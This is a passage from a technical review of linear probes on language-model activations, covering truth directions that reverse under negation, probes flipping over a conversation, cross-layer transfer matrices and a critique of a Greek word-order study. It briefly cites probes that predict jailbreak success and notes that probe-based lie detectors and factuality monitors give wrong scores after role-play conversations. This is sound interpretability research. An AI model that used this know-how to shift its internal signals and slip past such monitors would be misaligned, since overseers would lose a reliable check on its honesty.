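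Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect on random data, where a fair test should give an AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. In 49 real data sets, the bias lowered the AUC most where the classes were hard to separate, in several cases to exactly 0. Classifiers that separated the classes almost perfectly were hardly affected. In a layer curve, the bias would push the uninformative layers below 0.5 and barely change the informative ones, which would again look like a reversal. Stronger penalties on the weights increase the bias, because they pull the predictions closer to the share of positives.

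This problem can be fixed by giving every training set the same proportion of positives. With balanced classes, a researcher can hold out one positive and one negative example at a time. Austin and colleagues propose a method that also works for unbalanced classes. Each time an example is held out, they remove a random example of the opposite class from the training set. With this change, none of the 49 data sets had an AUC below 0.4.

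Running the whole analysis many times with shuffled labels will reveal both errors, since the average score should be 0.5 and a lower average suggests a faulty split. For paired data, the shuffle has to swap labels within pairs. If it ignores the pairs, near-copies receive the same label about as often as opposite labels, and the average can stay near 0.5 even with a faulty split.

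## Probes that reverse under negation or a changed context

Some contrast reversals are too consistent to be accidents of sampling or data splitting. In the best-documented case, described earlier, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranks negated ones in the wrong order. In at least one model, this happens only in the early layers. A gradual shift between two features can produce this change with depth even if neither feature reverses, so the change alone doesn't show that the network has reversed a truth direction.

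### A feature that changes sides

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace the problem to a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained on a language model's activations for true and false statements, all of them affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifier failed when they inserted "not" into such statements. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

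Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that such a feature might be how closely the city and the country in a sentence are associated, much like the explanation given earlier for the reversals in *Represented but misread*. With plus for yes and minus for no, the possible statements look like this:

| Statement | True | Affirmative | City and country match |
|---|---|---|---|
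| Paris is in France | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Peru | − | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | − | − | + |
| Paris is not in Peru | + | − | − |

The columns for truth and matching are identical for the two affirmative statements, so training on affirmative statements alone doesn't distinguish the two properties. If matching has the larger effect on the activations, the probe will mostly rely on it and classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

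A probe trained only on negated statements can also do well without detecting truth, by using matching with the sign reversed. Near-perfect scores across layers from separate probes for affirmative and negated statements therefore don't show that the network has computed which statements are true. Training one probe on true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, is a better test. Matching and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) then each have an AUC of 0.5 for truth, and no weighted sum of the two can rank the true statements above the false ones.

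Marks and Tegmark point out that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability of its text also reverses under negation. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, though it would make the sentence false. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish–English translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that made no factual claim. These probes were accurate on the translations but did worse than chance on sets where probable statements tend to be false. So the network represents text probability linearly, and a probe for it reverses as expected. This doesn't establish that probes trained on affirmative statements use text probability,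 since association between the words would produce the same reversal.

The reversal can also occur without the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y". A feature for whether x is larger than y would explain this, because x being larger makes the first kind of statement true and the second kind false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

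The direction that separates true from false statements can also change with depth. Marks and Tegmark plotted the leading principal components of LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements about cities and for their negations. The directions for the two sets were opposite in early layers, at right angles further up, and the same in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association and that a more abstract feature, possibly truth, becomes more prominent in later layers.

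### Two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues turned this idea into an equation. They took statements on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version, and stored the last token's activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They then approximated each activation as

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-dependent direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Its sign depends on the product τp, which for the statements about Paris is the same as the column for matching. The equation is therefore the same whether t_P is a truth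 direction that flips under negation or a direction for whether the city and country belong together.

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions by fitting them on five topics and applying them to the sixth. The AUC of t_G was close to 1 for most affirmative and negated sets, while the AUC of t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. A direction trained only on affirmative statements was a combination of t_G and t_P, which explains why it failed on negations.

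Bürger and colleagues then removed most of the variation unrelated to truth by averaging the activations for true and false statements separately in each set. The first two principal components of these averages explained more than 60% of the remaining variance and were almost identical to t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. The same two components explained about 10% of the variance in the activations before averaging. True and false city statements remained separable after they removed both directions, so there was also a smaller, topic-specific signal.

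The polarity direction, which points from negated to affirmative statements, is distinct from both t_G and t_P. Its AUC for truth is about 0.5 within either set, because all the statements in a set have the same polarity. Subtracting each set's average before fitting t_G and t_P removes polarity. Bürger and colleagues train a separate polarity direction for their lie detector, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. The detector correctly classified 94% of clear-cut lies and truthful replies in role-play scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

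### Probing every layer

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their spread. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) asked whether the result depends on this choice. They trained probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each of their nine tasks has 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. The table shows roughly where truth becomes readable in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 32-layer model they focus on.

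| Task | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | early to middle |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | early to middle |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | early to middle |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | early to middle |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | late |
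| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | late |
| Arithmetic with one, two or three operations | 37 + 15 = 52 | late |

From layer 4 onwards, the probe for single facts was almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But its AUC on negated facts was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, and by the middle layers it ranked them correctly. If Poulis and colleagues had tested only affirmative statements, layer 5 would have looked as good as layer 20.

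Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance the polarity-dependent and general directions each explain. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general one 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-dependent direction's share was shrinking. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture from layer 12 reflects a transition in the network's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

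The direction they measured, t_P, is the interaction between truth and polarity, so their statement that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity is misleading. A probe for polarity itself would have had an AUC of about 0.5 on the negated statements, and it could not have learned polarity from a training set of only affirmative statements. The early probes more likely detected whether the city and the country match.

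Memorisation may have contributed to the reversal, as it did with Yen's separated pairs, because every negated statement has an affirmative near-copy with the opposite label. But memorisation can't explain the reversal of t_P in Bürger and colleagues' data, because they tested t_P on topics outside the training set.

### How a mixture changes sign

The equation for the two directions shows how the AUC can go from near 0 to near 1 without either of them reversing. In affirmative statements p is +1, and in negated ones it is −1, so the mean differences between true and false statements are

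affirmative: 2(t_G + t_P)

negated: 2(t_G − t_P)

Suppose the probe direction is the affirmative mean difference. Whether it ranks negated statements correctly depends on the sign of its dot product with the negated mean difference. If g and p̂ are the lengths of t_G and t_P, then, leaving out the factor of 4,

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = g² − p̂²

The probe therefore reverses on negated statements whenever the polarity-dependent direction is longer than the general one. If the two directions are orthogonal, the cosine similarity between the two mean differences is (g² − p̂²) / (g² + p̂²). Their shares of the truth-related variance are then proportional to g² and p̂², so Poulis and colleagues' figures can be used directly in this formula. The last row uses invented figures to show a case where the general direction dominates.

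| Layer | General share, g² | Polarity-dependent share, p̂² | g² − p̂² | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Later layer (invented) | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.33 |

Both directions can keep the same orientation at every layer. Only their relative size has to change, and it can change gradually. The sign flips at the layer where the two are equally large, so that layer doesn't need to contain any special mechanism. The cosine also goes from negative through zero to positive, which matches the opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B.

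At layer 12, the formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements can't separate true negated statements from false ones. Bürger and colleagues found this at the same layer of LLaMA3-8B, a closely related model. The match is only approximate for trained probes because logistic regression also takes the covariance of the activations into account, so its sign can flip a few layers before or after the two shares are equal.

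Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a preprint by an independent researcher, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appeared in all four forms, true and false, affirmative and negated. The test facts were not in the training data, so memorised statements can't explain the result. At layer 14 of 28, a direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on them and 0.079 on negated statements. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated mean differences was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, this means p̂² was about 2.4 times g².

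The reversal was thus still strong halfway through this model's layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it had disappeared by the middle layers. In *Represented but misread*, two models without instruction training still showed it two thirds of the way through their layers. There seems to be no standard depth at which it disappears.

Vicidomini also extracted the main direction of the differences between paired true and false statements, pooling affirmative and negated pairs and using no truth labels. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. An unsupervised method may therefore find t_P, which reverses under negation, because t_P is the stronger of the two directions at that layer.

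### Checking for contradictions

The polarity-aware version of CCS, which Sadiekh and colleagues applied to harmful and harmless statements, tests for this problem directly. If a probe responds only to the content words, it will tend to accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. Sadiekh and colleagues measure this with a contradiction index. For a statement A and its opposite B, the index is

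p(A, yes) · p(B, yes) + p(A, no) · p(B, no)

where p is the probe's output for the statement followed by "Yes" or "No". If the outputs are 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" on both statements, the index is 0.82. If they are 0.9 and 0.1 for A but 0.1 and 0.9 for B, it is 0.18. A probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.5.

In one data set from Sadiekh and colleagues, every pair consists of a statement and its negation. "Not" occurs in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the harmless ones, so its presence does little to predict the class. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed the index by 0.32 on average. The index differed by only 0.07 between pairs made by negation and pairs made by rewording.

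This suggests that the probes responded to "not" as a word, not just to an extra token. It is weaker evidence that the models represent negation correctly, since the two statements in a "ttt" pair say much the same thing and any probe that reads their content should treat them alike. The averages also pool many layers, and include only those where the probe separated harmful from harmless statements with an accuracy of at least 0.625. Even among layers with an accuracy of 0.75 or more, the median index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 that a probe would get by always outputting 0.5. A plot of the index for each layer of a single model would better show where contradictions disappear.

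### Different tasks, different directions

Negation is an unusually clean case because the wrong feature is exactly opposed to truth in the test set. Most failures between tasks lack this exact opposition. In Poulis and colleagues' study, a probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on counting over five, although a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. The activations contained a usable signal, but the two-city probe's direction was nearly unrelated to it rather than opposed.

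The difficulty began with lists of three cities. With two, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting, which may be why the two-city task behaved like the simple factual ones. Longer lists also make the statements longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

The results for arithmetic were more mixed. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on equations with one operation had an average AUC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks. The same probe did much worse on equations with two operations, and worse still on those with three. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-operation equations reached an AUC of only about 0.65 on equations of the same kind. Comparing the arithmetic and factual directions at that layer would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model has a common direction for truth.

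A probe's direction can also depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the word "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual tasks, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones at many layers. Changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference. Leaving out "Answer:" brought the directions back close to the originals, so the question alone was not enough to change them. Replacing the question with a few random words and keeping "Answer:" also moved the directions, though less. Part of the change therefore seems to come from the answer format and part from the request to judge correctness.

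Mixing sources of statements can also make a single direction less accurate. In Vicidomini's Qwen model, a single direction had an AUC of 0.792 on one collection of factual statements but only 0.638 on a mixture of that collection and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A logistic-regression probe, which can combine many directions, fell only from 0.854 to 0.841. A single direction fitted to varied material may therefore look weak at some layers because the direction for truth differs between topics there, even if truth can be read for each topic separately.

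### Reversals over a conversation

A probe can also reverse at the same layer and on the same questions if the conversation before them changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and stored the activations at the token "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic-regression probe to identify the factual answers, using generic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

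For each later point in a conversation, they calculated a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

A positive margin means that the factual answers generally score higher. Offsets cancel out, so a negative margin is a sign of inversion.

In a first experiment, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the margin became negative even for basic science questions. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training set, with the factual answers still labelled as factual, and used the resulting, more robust probe in the main experiments.

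The main experiments used two scripted conversations, which Lampinen and colleagues inserted as if Gemma had produced them. One was a published discussion about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the margin was still positive for generic questions but negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. A conversation that Gemma did produce, with nearly the same user messages as the consciousness script, had a similar effect.

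The margin changed much less when the user framed the conversation as a request for a science-fiction story. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, and one about a language model becoming conscious had a moderate effect. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin moved back and forth depending on whose turn it was. After the chakra conversation, a single extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers brought the margin part of the way back.

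These reversals depend little on layer depth. In a layer-by-layer analysis, they appeared at about the layer where probes could first reliably read factuality, roughly 24 to 26, and remained fairly stable in later layers. Model size mattered more, since the effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B but could not test the other conversations, because that model answered the consciousness questions at about chance even without a preceding conversation.

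They also ran a steering experiment with a different direction, taken from the token just before the answer. Adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. In the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely. The direction's causal effect therefore reversed in one of the two conversations. The experiment does not test whether the model uses the factuality direction from the main experiments, which came from a different token.

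### Did the representation change, or was the probe reading something else?

The conversation results have two possible explanations. The probe may have measured factuality throughout, in which case the model came to represent the claims about chakras as it had represented facts. Or the probe may have measured something that usually coincides with factuality but did not in this conversation, such as whether an answer suits the role the model is playing.

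The matter can't be settled from the model's own answers, because they changed too. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions, while it still answered 95% of the generic questions correctly. Training with opposite-day examples had made the probe less dependent on which answer the user had asked for, but the probe could still use other cues that agreed with the facts in all the training examples. The role in a conversation may be one of those cues.

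Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, mainly because replayed scripts worked as well as real conversations and because the margin switched so quickly during the argument. They don't think the model's underlying knowledge or beliefs changed. This explanation combines the two readings, since the activations do change with the role, and the probe detects what counts as true within that role. The choice of reading doesn't matter for a monitoring system that has to flag false claims, because the scores are wrong in both cases.

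The evidence is much clearer for negation because researchers can build all four combinations of truth and polarity and measure the effect of matching separately. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements ranks both correctly once the general direction is strong enough. A similar design would work for conversations. After the conversation, researchers would ask questions about its topic, some where the role's answer is factual and some where it is not, and train a new probe on both kinds. If the new probe ranked the factual answers correctly on held-out questions, the information would still be there and the old probe would have been measuring something else. If it failed at layers where the same questions had been separable before the conversation, that would be evidence that the representation had changed, provided there were enough questions to train the probe.

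## Testing a probe from one layer at another

A researcher can test whether a property keeps the same direction across layers by training a probe at one layer and applying it unchanged to activations from another. Doing this for every pair of layers gives a transfer matrix, with one row per training layer and one column per test layer. Much of the evidence for the reversal claimed in the Greek word-order study described earlier comes from this kind of test.

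### A method from brain research

*Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) sets out the method for recordings of brain activity, where it is called temporal generalisation. A researcher trains a classifier at each moment after a stimulus, then tests it at every other moment on trials that were not in the training set. A sentence's activations hardly differ between neighbouring layers, so a test sentence likewise should not appear in the training data of any layer.

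In this invented example, the classes are two standard deviations apart at every layer, but the direction from one class to the other rotates 45 degrees every five layers, within the same plane. The cells contain AUCs.

| Trained at | Tested at 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| **10** | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| **15** | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
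| **20** | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| **25** | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The diagonal is the ordinary layer curve, which stays at 0.92. But a probe trained at layer 5 is useless at layer 15 and ranks the classes in reverse at layer 25. Since the direction turns at a constant rate, no single layer causes the reversal.

If high values fill a broad block of the matrix, the same direction works throughout that range of layers. If they lie only near the diagonal, each layer's own probe can read the property, but the direction keeps changing. *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes* (King, Gramfort and colleagues, 2014) reports both shapes in the brain activity of people listening to sequences of five sounds. When the last sound differed from the four before it, brain activity went through a series of short-lived patterns, which gave a narrow diagonal. When the whole sequence was unexpected,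 a single pattern lasted for several hundred milliseconds and gave a square block.

Regions below chance are harder to interpret. King and Dehaene describe an experiment in which a classifier learned to predict an image's position from brain activity just after the image appeared. When the image disappeared, the classifier's predictions were worse than chance, as if the activity had returned with the opposite sign. Several other studies found similar regions, and King and Dehaene list the cause of these regions as an open question. They recommend scoring the whole matrix with AUC rather than accuracy to guard against offsets.

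### What transfer between layers usually looks like

Most probes work well at layers near the one they were trained on and get gradually worse at layers further away. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found this for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy declined smoothly as the training and test layers got further apart. Small neural-network probes transferred over a wider range of layers than linear ones.

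Transfer also worked better towards deeper layers than towards earlier ones. This may be because the residual stream carries much of what the early blocks add through to late layers, while a late probe may depend on something that no early block has added. An artificial network in *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* behaved similarly over time steps. Classifiers trained on its late states worked over a wide range of steps but failed on the early ones. A late probe's failure at early layers is therefore unsurprising, and only a reliably inverted ranking would need a special explanation.

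The direction a probe finds can change completely between layers without reversing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, calculated from its choices how much it favoured each task, and trained linear probes to predict these values. The correlation between predicted and actual values was already about 0.6 at layer 2 and peaked at 0.825 at layer 32. Among layers from about 26 onwards, a probe trained at one layer predicted well at any other. Transfer between these layers and layers 2 to 17 was poor both ways. The early and late directions were almost perpendicular, so the late layers used a new format, not the early one with its sign flipped. An offset cannot explain the poor transfer, because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect a correlation.

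The width of the diagonal partly depends on how many layers the model has. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that concept directions rotated by 0.586 per layer, on its own scale, in GPT-2 but by only 0.118 in the much deeper Gemma 2 9B. Transfer over five layers is therefore a harder test in a 12-layer model than in a 40-layer one, and it is fairer to compare distances as fractions of each model's depth.

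The angle between two probe directions is not always a good guide to transfer. Take the earlier example of two coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and suppose they are uncorrelated. The directions (0.1, 2) and (0.1, −2) have a cosine similarity of −0.995, yet they rank the examples almost identically, because coordinate 2 hardly varies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

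similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the example it is 0.92. For truth probes tested on other kinds of statement, it explained 98% of the variation in AUC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The paper compared data sets at a fixed layer, but the formula also applies to probes from two layers. A clearly negative value means the old probe and the layer's own probe rank the test examples in roughly opposite orders. For brain recordings, *Temporal evolution of Neural Codes*, which shares an author with the Greek study, also proposes supplementing the matrix with a geometric analysis of the classifiers' coefficients.

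When probes trained at each layer are tested at the others, a sharp boundary in the matrix of results can come from how success is measured. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku and used 243 probes to test whether each digit was already present in each row, column and box. Probes from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly at one another's layers, but probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer. They conclude that the representation appears at layer 4. However, their measure counts a group of yes-or-no answers as correct only if every answer is right, so a gradual improvement in the individual answers could look like a jump.

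The same study has a clear example of an offset. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the mid-layer probes at later steps of a puzzle, the share of fully correct groups fell towards zero, but the AUC stayed at 1.0. As the grid fills, almost every digit is present almost everywhere, so thresholds learned from a sparse grid no longer work. Also computing the AUC for the layer matrix would show whether the early probes fail for the same reason.

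### The Greek word-order study

Zacharopoulos and colleagues studied what happens to grammatical information after the middle layers, where probes usually detect it best. Their main model was Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek-English model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B. The sentences contained relative clauses, as in "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". The usual, or canonical, order puts the clause's subject first, but Greek also allows "that likes the student" with the same meaning, because the article and noun ending mark the student as the subject.

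They generated 128 sentences from templates, in pairs that differed only in the word order of the clause. For each sentence and layer, they took the tokens after "that" and summarised their activations by mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). Logistic regression on these four numbers distinguished the two orders from the early layers on. Its AUC peaked in the middle layers and declined towards 0.5 in the final layers. The matrix had a broad block, from about layer 5 to layer 19, in which probes transferred well.

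For the main test, Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 together and applied it to each layer from 0 to 19. Its AUC was below 0.5 over a run of early layers, and a cluster test gave p < 0.01. They plot the AUC for each early layer but do not give the values in the text. They also calculated a sign score for every layer (the share of positive coefficients minus the share of negative ones). This score crossed zero around layer 22. A larger set of 1,024 sentences and two related Greek models gave the same general pattern.

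They conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the canonical form. They consider three other explanations:

- If the late layers had merely lost the information, transfer should have been near chance in both directions, without a strong bias towards one class.
- Compression of the features could cause a bias, but they think a coordinated change of sign in all four coefficients fits a systematic recoding better.
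- A mismatch between the probe and the new layer should have caused noisy errors, whereas the errors were almost the same for every sentence.

They acknowledge that establishing the conclusion would require intervening on the model. They also note that subject-first order and canonical order always coincide in their sentences, so the probe could track either.

### What the misclassified sentences show

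The argument against information loss and mismatch depends on the late probe having labeled 99.3% of non-canonical sentences canonical. But the probe also labeled 98.0% of canonical sentences canonical, which points to a misplaced threshold, because an inversion would have pushed many of them into the non-canonical class. Overall accuracy was 49.3%, which a probe with no useful information and a large offset would also achieve on balanced classes. The results therefore rule out neither information loss nor mismatch.

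The probe labelled 2.0% of canonical sentences as non-canonical, but only 0.7% of non-canonical ones, which hints at an inversion. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, these figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.39. This estimate is rough because the difference of 1.3 percentage points amounts to less than one sentence per layer among the 64 of each kind.

The claim about recoding also needs a test in the opposite direction, from earlier layers to later ones. When a late probe labels early activations canonical, this shows only which side of the late probe's boundary they lie on. To show that the late layers make non-canonical sentences look canonical, a probe trained on the middle layers would have to label non-canonical sentences canonical in the late layers, while still labelling canonical ones correctly. Zacharopoulos and colleagues report below-chance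 transfer only from late to early layers.

The offset may come from how they scaled the features. They subtracted each feature's median and divided by its interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), but they don't state whether they calculated these values separately at each layer. If they had, every feature would have a median of zero at every layer, and it would be odd for nearly all the scores to fall on one side of the threshold. The figures fit better if they calculated the medians and ranges on layers 20 to 31 and used them to scale the early layers too.

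Scaling early-layer features with the median and interquartile range from the late layers would also affect the ranking. Activations usually grow longer with depth, so suppose the variance feature has a median of 100 and an interquartile range of 20 in the late layers, but lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in the early ones. After scaling, every early sentence has a value of about −4.95, so the feature shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount and hardly affects their order. Skewness and kurtosis don't depend on the length of the activations, so they could largely determine the AUC. A below-chance AUC might then reflect a change in the shape of the distribution and reveal little about the other two features.

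### What the change of coefficients shows

The sign score is crude because a single fit with four coefficients can give only five values (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), and because small and large coefficients count equally. More importantly, each coefficient depends on how the features vary together, and skewness and kurtosis are linked because kurtosis is always at least one plus the square of skewness.

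The earlier example of correlated coordinates showed one weight changing sign while the class difference stayed the same. Zacharopoulos and colleagues describe a reversal of all four coefficients. When features are correlated, a change in their spread between layers can flip every weight. In this invented example with two features, positive examples are higher on feature 1 and lower on feature 2 at both layers, and the correlation within each class is −0.9.

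| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Class difference | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Standard deviations | (0.5, 2) | (2, 0.5) |
| Probe weights, up to scale | (3.1, 0.65) | (−0.65, −3.1) |
| AUC of the layer's own probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AUC of A's probe, with A's scaling at both layers | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| AUC of A's probe, with each layer scaled separately | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Both weights change sign although the class difference does not. The last two rows show that changing only the scaling can also turn weak but correct transfer into an almost perfect reversal. So the coefficients' sign changes and the below-chance AUC don't necessarily confirm each other, since changes in the features' variances could cause both.

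If the late probe were the middle-layer probe with its signs reversed, its AUC at each layer should be one minus the AUC of that layer's own probe. For example, where the layer's own probe reaches 0.8, the late probe should reach about 0.2. The late probe's AUC should therefore be lowest in the middle layers, where decoding is best. Zacharopoulos and colleagues plot both curves and shade the layers where the late probe is significantly below chance, but they do not compare the curves in this way.

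The flip could also come from sampling error, because decoding is weak in the late layers. Suppose one feature separates the orders with an AUC of 0.55, which corresponds to a class difference of 0.18 standard deviations. With 64 sentences of each kind, the standard error of that difference is also 0.18, so the estimated difference would have the wrong sign in about 16% of samples. With 512 of each kind, this would happen in fewer than 1%. The larger set therefore makes sampling error a less likely explanation, unless the late AUCs are even closer to 0.5. It doesn't rule out the scaling or the correlations as explanations, because they would be the same in both sets.

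Using only four features also makes opposite directions more likely. Two directions chosen independently and uniformly at random in four dimensions have a cosine similarity below −0.5 about one time in five. In 4,096 dimensions this practically never happens. A late probe that has lost the word-order signal could therefore point largely opposite to the earlier ones by chance. The two additional models are only weak evidence against this because they are closely related to the first.

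The decline in late layers may come from using only the four statistics. In the single-author preprint *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) trained probes on full hidden states to tell whether a model had been given a correct or an incorrect one-word answer to a factual question. In six models, accuracy peaked between about a fifth and half of the way up the network, then fell by only 0.07 to 0.12. Word order may behave differently, but a probe trained on full hidden states might still detect it well in Krikri's last layers.

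### What would decide the question

Five analyses would help distinguish an inversion from the other explanations. Zacharopoulos and colleagues have released their sentences, activations and code, so at least some of these analyses could be done without running the model again.

1. **Class means.** Plot the average of each feature for both word orders at every layer, before any scaling. If the differences change sign around layer 22, the classes really do change places on those features. If only the coefficients change sign, the cause is the covariance.
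2. **Sign stability.** Draw new samples of sentence pairs, keeping each pair together, and refit the probes. A coefficient that is positive in 55% of the samples has no established sign.
3. **Centring.** Subtract each layer's own median to remove most of the offset, and use the same scale for all the layers. After an inversion, the probe should then mislabel a majority of *both* kinds of sentence.
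4. **Full hidden states.** Repeat the transfer test with vectors of all 4,096 coordinates, such as the average over the tokens in the clause. A reversal that appears only in the four statistics would be a fact about those statistics.
5. **Null directions.** Swap the labels at random within sentence pairs, in the same way at every layer, retrain the late probe and record its lowest AUC in layers 0 to 19. Repeating this a thousand times shows how low the AUC gets by chance.

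The published p-value cannot replace the last analysis. The cluster test compares the AUC with 0.5, presumably across the ten rounds of cross-validation, and those rounds share most of their training sentences. A direction unrelated to word order could therefore have an AUC below 0.5 in all ten. Replacing the logistic regression with a mean difference would not avoid the problem. In Yen's study of overwritten facts, the AUC of the mean difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.92 across layers, as erratic as that of the trained probe.

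The embedding layer also provides a built-in control. Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, and Llama models do not add position information to the embeddings. The two sentences should therefore have identical values on all four statistics at this layer, and any fixed probe must have an AUC of exactly 0.5. A different value would point to an error in tokenisation, extraction or scoring. In the next few layers, the two word orders can differ only through what the first blocks have added, so the class differences there may be small. If the below-chance region lies mainly in those layers, it would be poor evidence that the network later reverses a well-developed representation of word order.

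## Interventions at different depths

Even if all five analyses confirmed an inversion in the Greek study, they would not show that Krikri uses the word-order signal when it predicts the next word. Showing that requires an intervention, which changes the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes something from the activations to test whether the model needs it, while steering adds something to test whether the output changes accordingly.

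In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues combined probes with removal in a method called amnesic probing. As Jiang describes it, they erased a property from the activations by removing one probe direction after another, then measured how the model's behaviour changed. A simpler version that removes only one probe's direction is now more common.

### Deleting one direction

To delete a probe direction, the researcher scales it to length 1, which gives ŵ, and subtracts each activation's component along it:

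h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

The original probe then gives every activation the same score. Researchers often take a large drop in the model's task accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property from the layer. Jiang tested this assumption by training a new probe on the altered activations.

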